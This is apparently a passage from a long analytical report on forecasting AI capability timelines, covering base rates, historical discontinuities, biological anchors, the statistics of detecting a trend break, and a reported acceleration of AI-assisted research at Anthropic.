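A straight line drawn early in this process gives a date that is far too late. Suppose the best score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI rises from 2% to 8% in six months. If it kept gaining six points every six months, it would take nearly seven more years to reach 90%, but the formula gives about 19 months. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, warns that linear extrapolation could put saturation decades or even centuries away on tasks that AI systems did very badly at the time, such as remote work and robotics. He describes a 2012 forecast by the economist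 Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Extrapolating their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

Erdil still expects extrapolation to work well for tasks that AI can already do with some competence, but he objects to using it for tasks that AI cannot do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, so a forecaster who looked for analogues among the abilities it listed would have had no basis for forecasting either. The formula has a similar limit, because it relies on difficulty estimates that are least certain for the newest benchmarks.

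### Borrowing forecast errors from other technologies

Other technologies offer many more finished histories, though they are less like AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and beer. They took each technology's rate of improvement from its own past, without assuming it would match another's, and used the other histories to learn how wrong such forecasts usually are.

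Their forecast extends the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. With m past changes to average and a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The τ in the last bracket comes from random shocks, which accumulate year by year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, which takes the forecast further off course every year. Dividing each error by K and by the growth due to the horizon puts the errors of beer and transistors on one scale, so Farmer and Lafond could pool them.

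To test the formula for forecast errors, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each possible past year, using the five most recent yearly changes, and compared them with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. An unusually good or bad year tended to carry over into the next, and once they allowed for this, the predicted spread fitted well. For solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year, they gave a 5% probability that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

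The same arithmetic can put an error range on an AI trend. Suppose a capability index rose by 10, 14, 12, 16 and 13 points in the last five years. The average is 13, so the forecast gain over the next three years is 39 points. K is about 2.2, so the formula gives a typical error of about 7 points, or about 10 after doubling the squared error. At 13 points a year, an error of 10 points shifts the forecast date of a milestone by about nine months.

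It is uncertain whether AI belongs in the same group as these 53 technologies, about three-quarters of which were chemicals and metals. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 other technologies that showed no clear improvement over their full history, but a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude them. In their data, technologies that improved faster had larger random variations, so forecast errors for AI may be large too. The forecast errors in the study do include the effects of structural breaks in these histories, which were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

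*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### How often progress jumps

A pooled error range allows for jumps only as often as they occurred in the pool. AI Impacts looked for jumps directly and measured how many years early each one came. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The record span grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year from 1826 to 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate.

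AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend and equaled more than 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The average chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% a decade, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Forecasts that ignore them will therefore usually be right, but their occasional errors will be large.

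These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies in a separate count. It suggests that perhaps a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 8% of the 50.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend assumed before it. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising, as the record suggests. A jump in AI capability would likewise look smaller to someone who already expected progress to accelerate.

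*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could finally fly the whole way. By then they were far faster than ships, so the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Someone tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump. AI systems might similarly become more reliable steadily for years, then take over a job suddenly once they make few enough mistakes to work unsupervised.

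Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. But two trends are a small sample, and the image trend covered only two years of earlier competition results. A more useful finding for AI forecasters may be that jumps tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking.

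### Chances from years without success

In 2021 Tom Davidson of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used past technologies to estimate the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He based the estimate only on when research began, how much effort had gone into it since, how often comparable projects succeed, and the fact that nobody had built AGI yet. He deliberately left out what AI systems had achieved.

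The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(n + 2) after n failed attempts. Before the first attempt, this is 50%, whatever counts as an attempt. If each year since the founding of AI research in 1956 is one attempt, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year, but if each month is one, the chance for that same year is 12/13, or 92%.

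Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability p, chosen to suit the length of the trial. In the simplest version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1/(n + 1/p),

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(n + m + 1/p − 1).

He used four reference classes to choose p: ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to develop, high-impact technologies, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. He favoured values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for one-year trials. The table applies the formula to the 64 years without AGI from 1957 to 2020.

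| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* gives Davidson's central estimate as 8%. This is near the top of his range for yearly trials because he also counted trials by research effort and by computing power. Both have grown, so these counts put more trials in recent years than in earlier ones.

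When the first-trial probability is low, more years without AGI have little effect on the forecast. If that probability is 1 in 300, ten more years without AGI would lower the chance for the following year only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 374. An impressive new model has no effect unless it is AGI. The 8% estimate is therefore a starting point that forecasters should adjust for what AI can now do.

One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that the first trial in a long research programme is not a clear event with a sensible probability. Reference classes partly avoid this objection, since a forecaster can estimate the share of comparable projects that succeed within 50 years without defining a trial. But the forecaster then has to decide which projects are comparable, which is the reference class problem. A transformation of society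 and a mathematical proof have little in common, and the table shows how much the forecast depends on the rate taken from them.

### The brain as an analogue

The human brain is the only known system with the full range of abilities that AGI would need. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her forecast date is when someone could afford that much computation.

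Cotra used several comparisons, called biological anchors. The lowest was the computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood, which may be as few as about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation in the evolution that produced the brain, up to about 10⁵² operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model at the time, had taken about 10²³. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and also forecast how effective compute (the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow. The median date was 2052, according to Epoch AI.

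Astral Codex Ten's review compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. The large error was in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, when Cotra had expected a gain of about 30%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

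A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. If AGI needed 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020 and growth stayed constant, the wait would be

12 / log₁₀(annual growth)

years. That is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth, so this error alone moves the date from about 2042 to 2032.

The error came from a poorly chosen analogue within the larger comparison. Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the image classifier that passed beginner level in 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. Cotra then reduced the rate, reasoning that progress would be slower on broader tasks with no clear benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had acknowledged spending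 the least time on this part of the model.

The choice of anchor has mattered less. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, hardly changes the result because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, though it says this may be luck. Forecasters can check growth in computing against records, but they won't know whether a brain's worth of computation is enough until someone builds AGI. The corrected model's date of 2030 matches many current expectations, but this is weaker evidence than matching an outcome.

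Erdil uses the brain to estimate how soon AI research will find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life, and AI companies can already afford both. They lack the algorithm, which evolution found with at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. If AI research has used 10³⁰ operations so far and is equally likely to find the algorithm in each further tenfold increase up to 10⁴⁵, there are 15 such steps. Erdil expects about three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of finding it by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. If research has used only 10²⁶ operations so far, the initial figure is 16%. The assumption that every step is equally likely to succeed affects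 the result much more, and there is no past case to test it on.

### The dispute over the outside view

The main argument for base rates is that detailed stories are easy to believe. A forecaster with an account of how AGI will arrive by a certain year may be making the same mistake as Kahneman's curriculum team, and one who starts from a base rate has to show what makes this case different. The methods give very different dates. In Epoch AI's review, all three models based on broad historical patterns had medians after 2100, while Cotra's model had a median of 2052.

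Critics reply that AI forecasters often appeal to base rates without using any. *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lists methods that people have called the outside view, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, intuitively adjusting for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class. The evidence for reference class forecasting comes from large sets of similar, completed cases, and he objects to people using that evidence to justify a loose analogy with one or two cases. Cotra's model appears on both his list of outside-view methods and his list of things people call the inside view.

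Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes themselves, and gives Davidson's four as a proper use of the term. He wants forecasters to name their method so that others can judge it. He also rejects the claim that, because nobody has seen AGI arrive, forecasters must rely on the outside view. He argues that past cases would be a much better guide if AGI had arrived many times before.

Some commenters on the essay defend the term "outside view", arguing that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful term. One distinguishes between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, and finds the distinction helpful even when neither is more reliable. Another says that remembering to take the outside view has often improved their predictions, and that the slogan against it has tended to make discussions worse. Kokotajlo calls their milder proposal, asking people what they mean by the term,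 very sensible, but still favors banning it. The remaining disagreement is about whether a ban helps in practice, and both sides have only anecdotes.

Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's model an average weight of 0.50 and Davidson's 0.28, and the weighted combination of all five models in the review had a median of 2089. Some staff gave the two approaches equal weight, while others preferred models built on AI's own inputs. Developments since 2020 favour the second group, because Cotra's model could use the faster growth in effective compute to produce an earlier date, while Davidson's could include it only as more trials. This still doesn't show which model gives the right date for AGI.

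Some models also account for AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, which none of these comparisons includes. They divide research into tasks, estimate when AI will be able to do each, and feed the extra progress back into the forecast. Past technologies such as steamships are poor analogues for this because they did not design their own successors. In 2023 Davidson added such a feedback loop to Cotra's model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox then put newer data on computing and algorithms into that version, and the date moved another 13 years earlier, to 2030. Correcting the measured inputs therefore accounts for most of the change from 2053, while the strength of the feedback is still largely a matter of judgement.

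## Whether past cases survive a change in the pace of progress

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. A forecaster who kept using the older gains as analogues would have predicted dates for later milestones that were far too late. The older cases might still be useful if adjusted, but the right adjustment depends on what changed, and the evidence about a recent change usually comes from a handful of models.

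### Three kinds of break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series of results. Suppose a lab gains 2 points a quarter, and then something changes in the fourth quarter.

| What changes | Gains in six successive quarters | Best forecast of the next gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| The level jumps once | 2, 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 | 2 |
| The growth rate doubles | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |
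| The index starts counting each point as two | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 4 on the new scale, 2 on the old one |

If capability jumps once and then grows at its old rate, the earlier gains are still good analogues for later ones, but from a new starting point. If the growth rate rises, the earlier gains underestimate later ones. If only the measuring instrument has changed, the lab is improving as before, and the forecaster can use the old cases after converting them to the new scale.

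The last two rows contain the same numbers, so a forecaster can't tell from the published scores whether the lab or the index changed. Telling these apart requires models scored on both versions of a test, like the seven that Costa used to compare METR's old and new time horizon tasks. At the end of the fourth quarter, the forecaster has also seen just one unusually large gain and can't yet tell whether it is a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

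### How analysts detect a break

The usual method is to fit the data twice, once with a straight line and once with a line that can bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T).

Here t is time and T is the date of the break. The slope is b before T and b + c afterwards. The bent line has two extra numbers to adjust, c and T, so it always fits at least as well as the straight one. Analysts therefore penalise it for the extra numbers, commonly with one of two scores:

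AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of data points and k is the number of adjustable numbers. A lower score is better.

Epoch AI used this method on 17 models that had set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates, and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. Adding the bend lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, even though both penalize the two extra parameters. The AIC and BIC formulas imply that the bend reduced the squared errors by about 42%.

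Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The bent line scored better on AIC in about 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%. The size and date of the change were much less certain. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Scores for models from before 2023 are also very uncertain, because few benchmarks cover them.

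This kind of search finds breaks too easily. The best of 5,000 dates will fit well partly by luck, but the formulas penalize the date as if it were one ordinary parameter. Ho and colleagues measured the problem with simulated models. When every model's pace doubled and the scores were moderately noisy, a similar procedure detected the change within two to three months. But when nothing had changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

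A false alarm rate that high makes any single alarm weak evidence. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling and the method catches every one. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so 23% of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. On the real scores, their method put the break in April 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just under the 2.0 they required for an alarm.

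A recent change in pace is harder to detect because few models have come out since. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a trend line for the frontier, with a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time. The last record-setting model in the data was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from 9 June. If the pace had doubled that day, a model exactly on the new trend would still have fallen inside the range if it was released before about mid-November. Even a model outside the range could have been a one-time jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

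### What changed in 2024

Progress can speed up gradually as well as at a single bend in a trend line. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves were a straight line, a line with one possible bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that could steepen over time. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine learning code.

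Epoch AI scored the curves with an expanding window that added one data point at a time, as in Pimpale and colleagues' backtests. Before running the test, it chose forecast errors up to six months ahead as the main score. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions on those three came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, but their forecasts differ greatly over longer periods, and one, the hyperbolic curve, reaches infinity on a finite date. The test therefore supports a faster pace for the next six months but can't show whether the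 pace will keep increasing.

The September 2026 update put the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. When the first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace, so 2024 seems to have brought both a jump and faster growth.

The jump may also explain why the earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. That analysis used a bent line with no gap, which has to start the steeper slope early to make up for a jump. The two lines in the September update, extended backwards, cross in February 2024. Forecasters may therefore be wrong to look for the cause of the change in April 2024.

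WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

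The cause is also uncertain. Around the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), models began writing out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer. These changes came too close together for anyone to tell from the scores what effect each one had.

Some of the acceleration could also come from changes in how the index weights different skills. Suppose models steadily gain 20 points a year in mathematics and 5 in everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 12.5 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of mathematics to 80%, the index rises by 17 points a year, although models are not improving faster in either area. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its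 weight. The result for WeirdML, a single test, would also fit this explanation.

Time horizons give some support for a real change, since METR measures them with its own tasks. Epoch AI found that they began growing about 40% faster in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which means 75% faster growth. But METR's tasks are also mostly technical work with checkable answers, so they could share a bias with the ECI. There is good evidence that progress on such tasks has been faster since 2024, but much weaker evidence that the pace exactly doubled or that progress in other kinds of work changed in the same way.

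### A second acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking for signs that AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

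The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

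Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

These differences can change a forecast by several months. Suppose a lab was gaining 14 points a year and its next milestone is 15 points away. At that pace, the lab would reach the milestone in about 13 months. At 1.1 times the old pace it would take about 12 months, at 1.9 times about 7, and at 2.9 times just over 4.

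Outsiders had also disagreed about whether this break was a single jump or a change in the growth rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that public models alone made a reasonable case for a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models and no change in the growth rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) That case is hard to maintain because newer internal models continued to improve at a faster rate. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released.

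Public data would have shown this change in pace late. In Epoch AI's September update, no model up to 13 August had beaten the score that Claude Fable 5 set in June. By then the record was about 2 points below the trend line, well inside the expected range, so the public scores showed no second break. Three of the internal models METR studied finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and a library of public models could not have included them.

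### What a missed break costs

A forecaster who misses a change in growth rate makes an error that grows with the distance to the milestone. If the milestone is G points away, the forecast is late by

G × (1/old rate − 1/new rate).

Epoch AI's rounded rates are 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. A milestone 15 points away would take 1.9 years at the old rate and one year at the new one, so a forecast based on the old rate would be 10.5 months too late. For a milestone 30 points away, it would be 21 months too late. If half the past cases come from before the break and half from after it, their average pace is 11.5 points a year, and the forecast for the 15-point milestone is still nearly four months too late.

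Missing a jump is less serious than missing a change in pace, because the error doesn't grow with the distance to the milestone. At 14 points a year, missing a jump of 4.7 points makes every later forecast date four months too late, whether the milestone is 15 points away or 50.

Assuming a change in pace that hasn't happened can be just as harmful. If the rate is still 8 points a year and the forecaster assumes 15, the forecast for the 15-point milestone is 10.5 months too early. Since the tests raise so many false alarms, a forecaster should give a date for each rate and say how likely each one is. With a 60% chance that the faster rate is real, the average wait is about 1.4 years, but the milestone wouldn't arrive then at either rate.

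### Dropping or discounting older cases

The simplest remedy is to use only cases from after the break. This removes the bias from the old growth rate but leaves fewer cases, which makes the average noisier. In the next invented example, a lab has eight recorded quarters from before a break, when it gained an average of 2 points a quarter. It now gains an average of 3.75, and the gains in individual quarters have a standard deviation of 2 around these averages. The table gives the typical error in the forecaster's estimate of the new quarterly pace.

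| Quarters since the break | Old quarters dropped | All quarters counted equally | Best weighting | Best weight on the old average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 12% |

One quarter after the break, the old cases are still worth keeping in full, even though the growth rate has nearly doubled. From the second quarter it is better to drop them than to count them equally, but giving them some weight is better still. After two years they hardly matter. The best weight on the old average is

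(σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + δ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of single quarters, n and m are the numbers of new and old quarters, and δ is the change in pace. A larger change or a longer new record lowers the weight.

Soon after a break, a forecaster doesn't know δ. They can estimate it from earlier breaks, and a rough estimate is often enough because the error changes slowly near the best weight. They can also reduce the weights steadily with age, so that each quarter counts for, say, 80% as much as the quarter after it. This doesn't require a date for the break, but it gives too little weight to useful older data when nothing has changed.

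Enough time has passed since 2024 to drop the older data for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI bases its current trend for reasoning models on 13 record-setting models over 21 months. It is harder to decide whether to drop the data from before the possible break at Anthropic in October 2025. About a year of data had accumulated by METR's assessment, and if Anthropic resembled the lab in the table, the older pace would still deserve about a fifth of the weight.

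### Correcting by recent errors

Another remedy keeps the old trend and adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. This works well after a jump. If a lab jumps 6 points above its trend line and then continues at the old pace, only one forecast is 6 points too low, because adding 6 to every later forecast corrects the error. ECHO learns a more elaborate correction from its model's recent errors.

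Adding the latest error to a forecast works less well as a correction after a change in growth rate. In the invented lab, the old trend falls another 1.75 points behind each quarter. The correction removes the shortfall so far but keeps the old slope, so a forecast one quarter ahead is 1.75 points too low and a forecast eight quarters ahead is 14 points too low.

Each correction also carries over any chance variation in the last result. If one model scores 3 points above trend by luck, the next forecast will be 3 points too high. Averaging several recent errors reduces this problem but delays the response to a real break. For AI, this method is useful mainly for forecasts a quarter or two ahead, since it needs only a short record and doesn't require the forecaster to decide what kind of break has occurred.

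### Learning from earlier recessions

Economists can test forecasting methods on a longer record of sudden changes. During the 2008 recession, professional forecasters and US Federal Reserve staff predicted much higher growth in industrial production than occurred. *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises* (Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong, 2017) tested whether earlier downturns could have helped improve these forecasts.

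Their method begins with a standard forecast from the series' own recent values and errors. It then searches the past for stretches of months that resemble the latest ones, giving recent months more weight, and checks how wrong the standard model was just after each of those stretches. The new forecast is

standard forecast + average of (actual − standard forecast) in the matched cases.

Suppose the standard model predicts that production will fall by 0.5% next month. In the three most similar past months, production growth was 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points below the model's forecast. The average correction is −1.0 points, so the new forecast is a fall of 1.5%.

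One version of the method compares the levels of the two stretches. Another first subtracts each stretch's average, so two similar declines can match even if they started from different levels. Forecasters choose how many months to match and how many cases to average based on how well each choice would have forecast earlier data.

Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong used monthly US data covering about five decades. Their one-month-ahead forecasts were almost always at least as good as the standard model's, which were never significantly better. The largest gains came during the 2008 recession, for series such as employment, industrial production and personal income. Most of the matches for that period came from the recessions of the early 1980s, with a few from 1975. With house prices added, the method forecast 60% of the series significantly better than the linear models did.

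Forecasts three to 12 months ahead also beat the standard model, though the evidence was weaker for several series. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2023) later ran a real-time test covering 1999 to 2015 and again found that the method did particularly well in the 2008 recession.

The method did well partly because the past data it searched for matches included earlier recessions. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong note that previous studies of nearest-neighbour forecasts used shorter and calmer periods and found smaller benefits. Matching also helps only when a series moves persistently in one direction for a while. It did not improve forecasts of hourly earnings, which did not move this way.

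The Covid recession of 2020 was a harder case because the collapse went far beyond earlier ones. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, which uses a large set of British economic data, points out that some machine learning methods cannot extrapolate. Decision trees, for example, predict averages of past outcomes, so their forecasts can't be worse than the worst outcome on record. Methods that include a linear part can predict worse outcomes, as can methods that correct a standard forecast using past errors. A forecaster in 2020 could have added the forecast errors from 2008 to a forecast that was already falling, though this would have assumed that two recessions with different causes develop in similar ways.

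An AI forecaster could use earlier breaks in the same way, but there are very few. The 2024 acceleration is the only one that analysts have found across the frontier, and METR's finding at Anthropic would be a second. With one earlier case, the best analogue for a new acceleration is a growth rate 1.85 times the old one (Epoch AI's interval is 1.3 to 3.1). That interval covers only the uncertainty in measuring one break, but a forecaster most needs to know how much breaks differ from one another.

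Past cases are also a poor guide to how long a faster pace lasts. In Epoch AI's data, the pace that began with reasoning models had lasted 21 months by June 2026 without slowing. This period is censored, like the lag of a follower that has not caught up. No completed case exists for comparison, because the AI frontier has not yet returned to an earlier pace after speeding up. Recessions suit this method much better because economies have entered and left them many times.

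AI Impacts found that jumps in other technologies tended to coincide with lasting changes in their growth rates. This gives forecasters a reason to check for a new rate after any large jump in AI capability, but technologies such as steamships and bridges are weak evidence about how much the rate will change.

### Forecasting position instead of pace

Forecasters can avoid relying on the growth rate by forecasting how far one group is behind another. This helps only if lags stay steadier than growth rates when the pace changes. A rough check is to measure, from the scores in Epoch AI's September update, how long it took an open-weight model to equal or beat each record-setting model.

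The average lag was 6.5 months for the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all before the first reasoning models, and 6.7 months for the ten from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex. The frontier's growth rate roughly doubled between the two periods, so the lag looks much steadier in months than in points. A follower seven months behind is about 4 points behind when the leader gains 6 points a year, and about 8 points behind when the leader gains 14.

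The average lag before an open-weight model matched a record was similar in the earlier and later periods, but this is partly a coincidence. Without GPT-4's 16-month lag, the earlier average falls to about four months. The five earlier lags are also far from independent, because Llama 3.1-405B ended four of them on the same day. The later average is somewhat too low because it leaves out three records that no open-weight model had matched by mid-August 2026. On this evidence, lags probably changed less than the growth rate across 2024, but they may still have lengthened by half or more.

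A steady lag between the leader and its followers doesn't help predict when the leader will reach a capability. But if progress speeds up, a forecaster who has revised the leader's date can still add the same lag to estimate the followers' dates, provided they speed up too.

### Whether AI-assisted research has a precedent

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which suggests that AI's share of the acceleration has been growing.

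A growing contribution from AI makes past gains harder to use in forecasts. Suppose a lab was gaining 14 points a year and now gains 27. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 13 points, it adds about 10 points a year, and the lab would gain about 17 without it. If better models double AI's contribution next year, the pace rises to about 37. If human decisions or the time needed for experiments become the limit, the pace may stay near 27. An earlier lab that gained 27 points in a year with little help from AI would be a poor comparison in either case.

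Measures of individual productivity don't establish how much AI progress has sped up. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that conclusion.

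People who follow the subject closely had also expected less acceleration, so their knowledge had not given them a reliable precedent. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Anthropic itself may be the closest analogue. If other labs start using AI in research as heavily, Anthropic's record since October 2025 could help forecast how much they will speed up, though for now it is one unfinished case. To find labs at the same stage, a forecaster would need to know how much of the research AI was doing at each stage, which kinds of work it sped up and how much computing power it used.

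Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said AI was speeding up its research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. McCandlish defended the removals by saying that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic therefore has reason to keep private most of the information that would help outsiders use it as an analogue.
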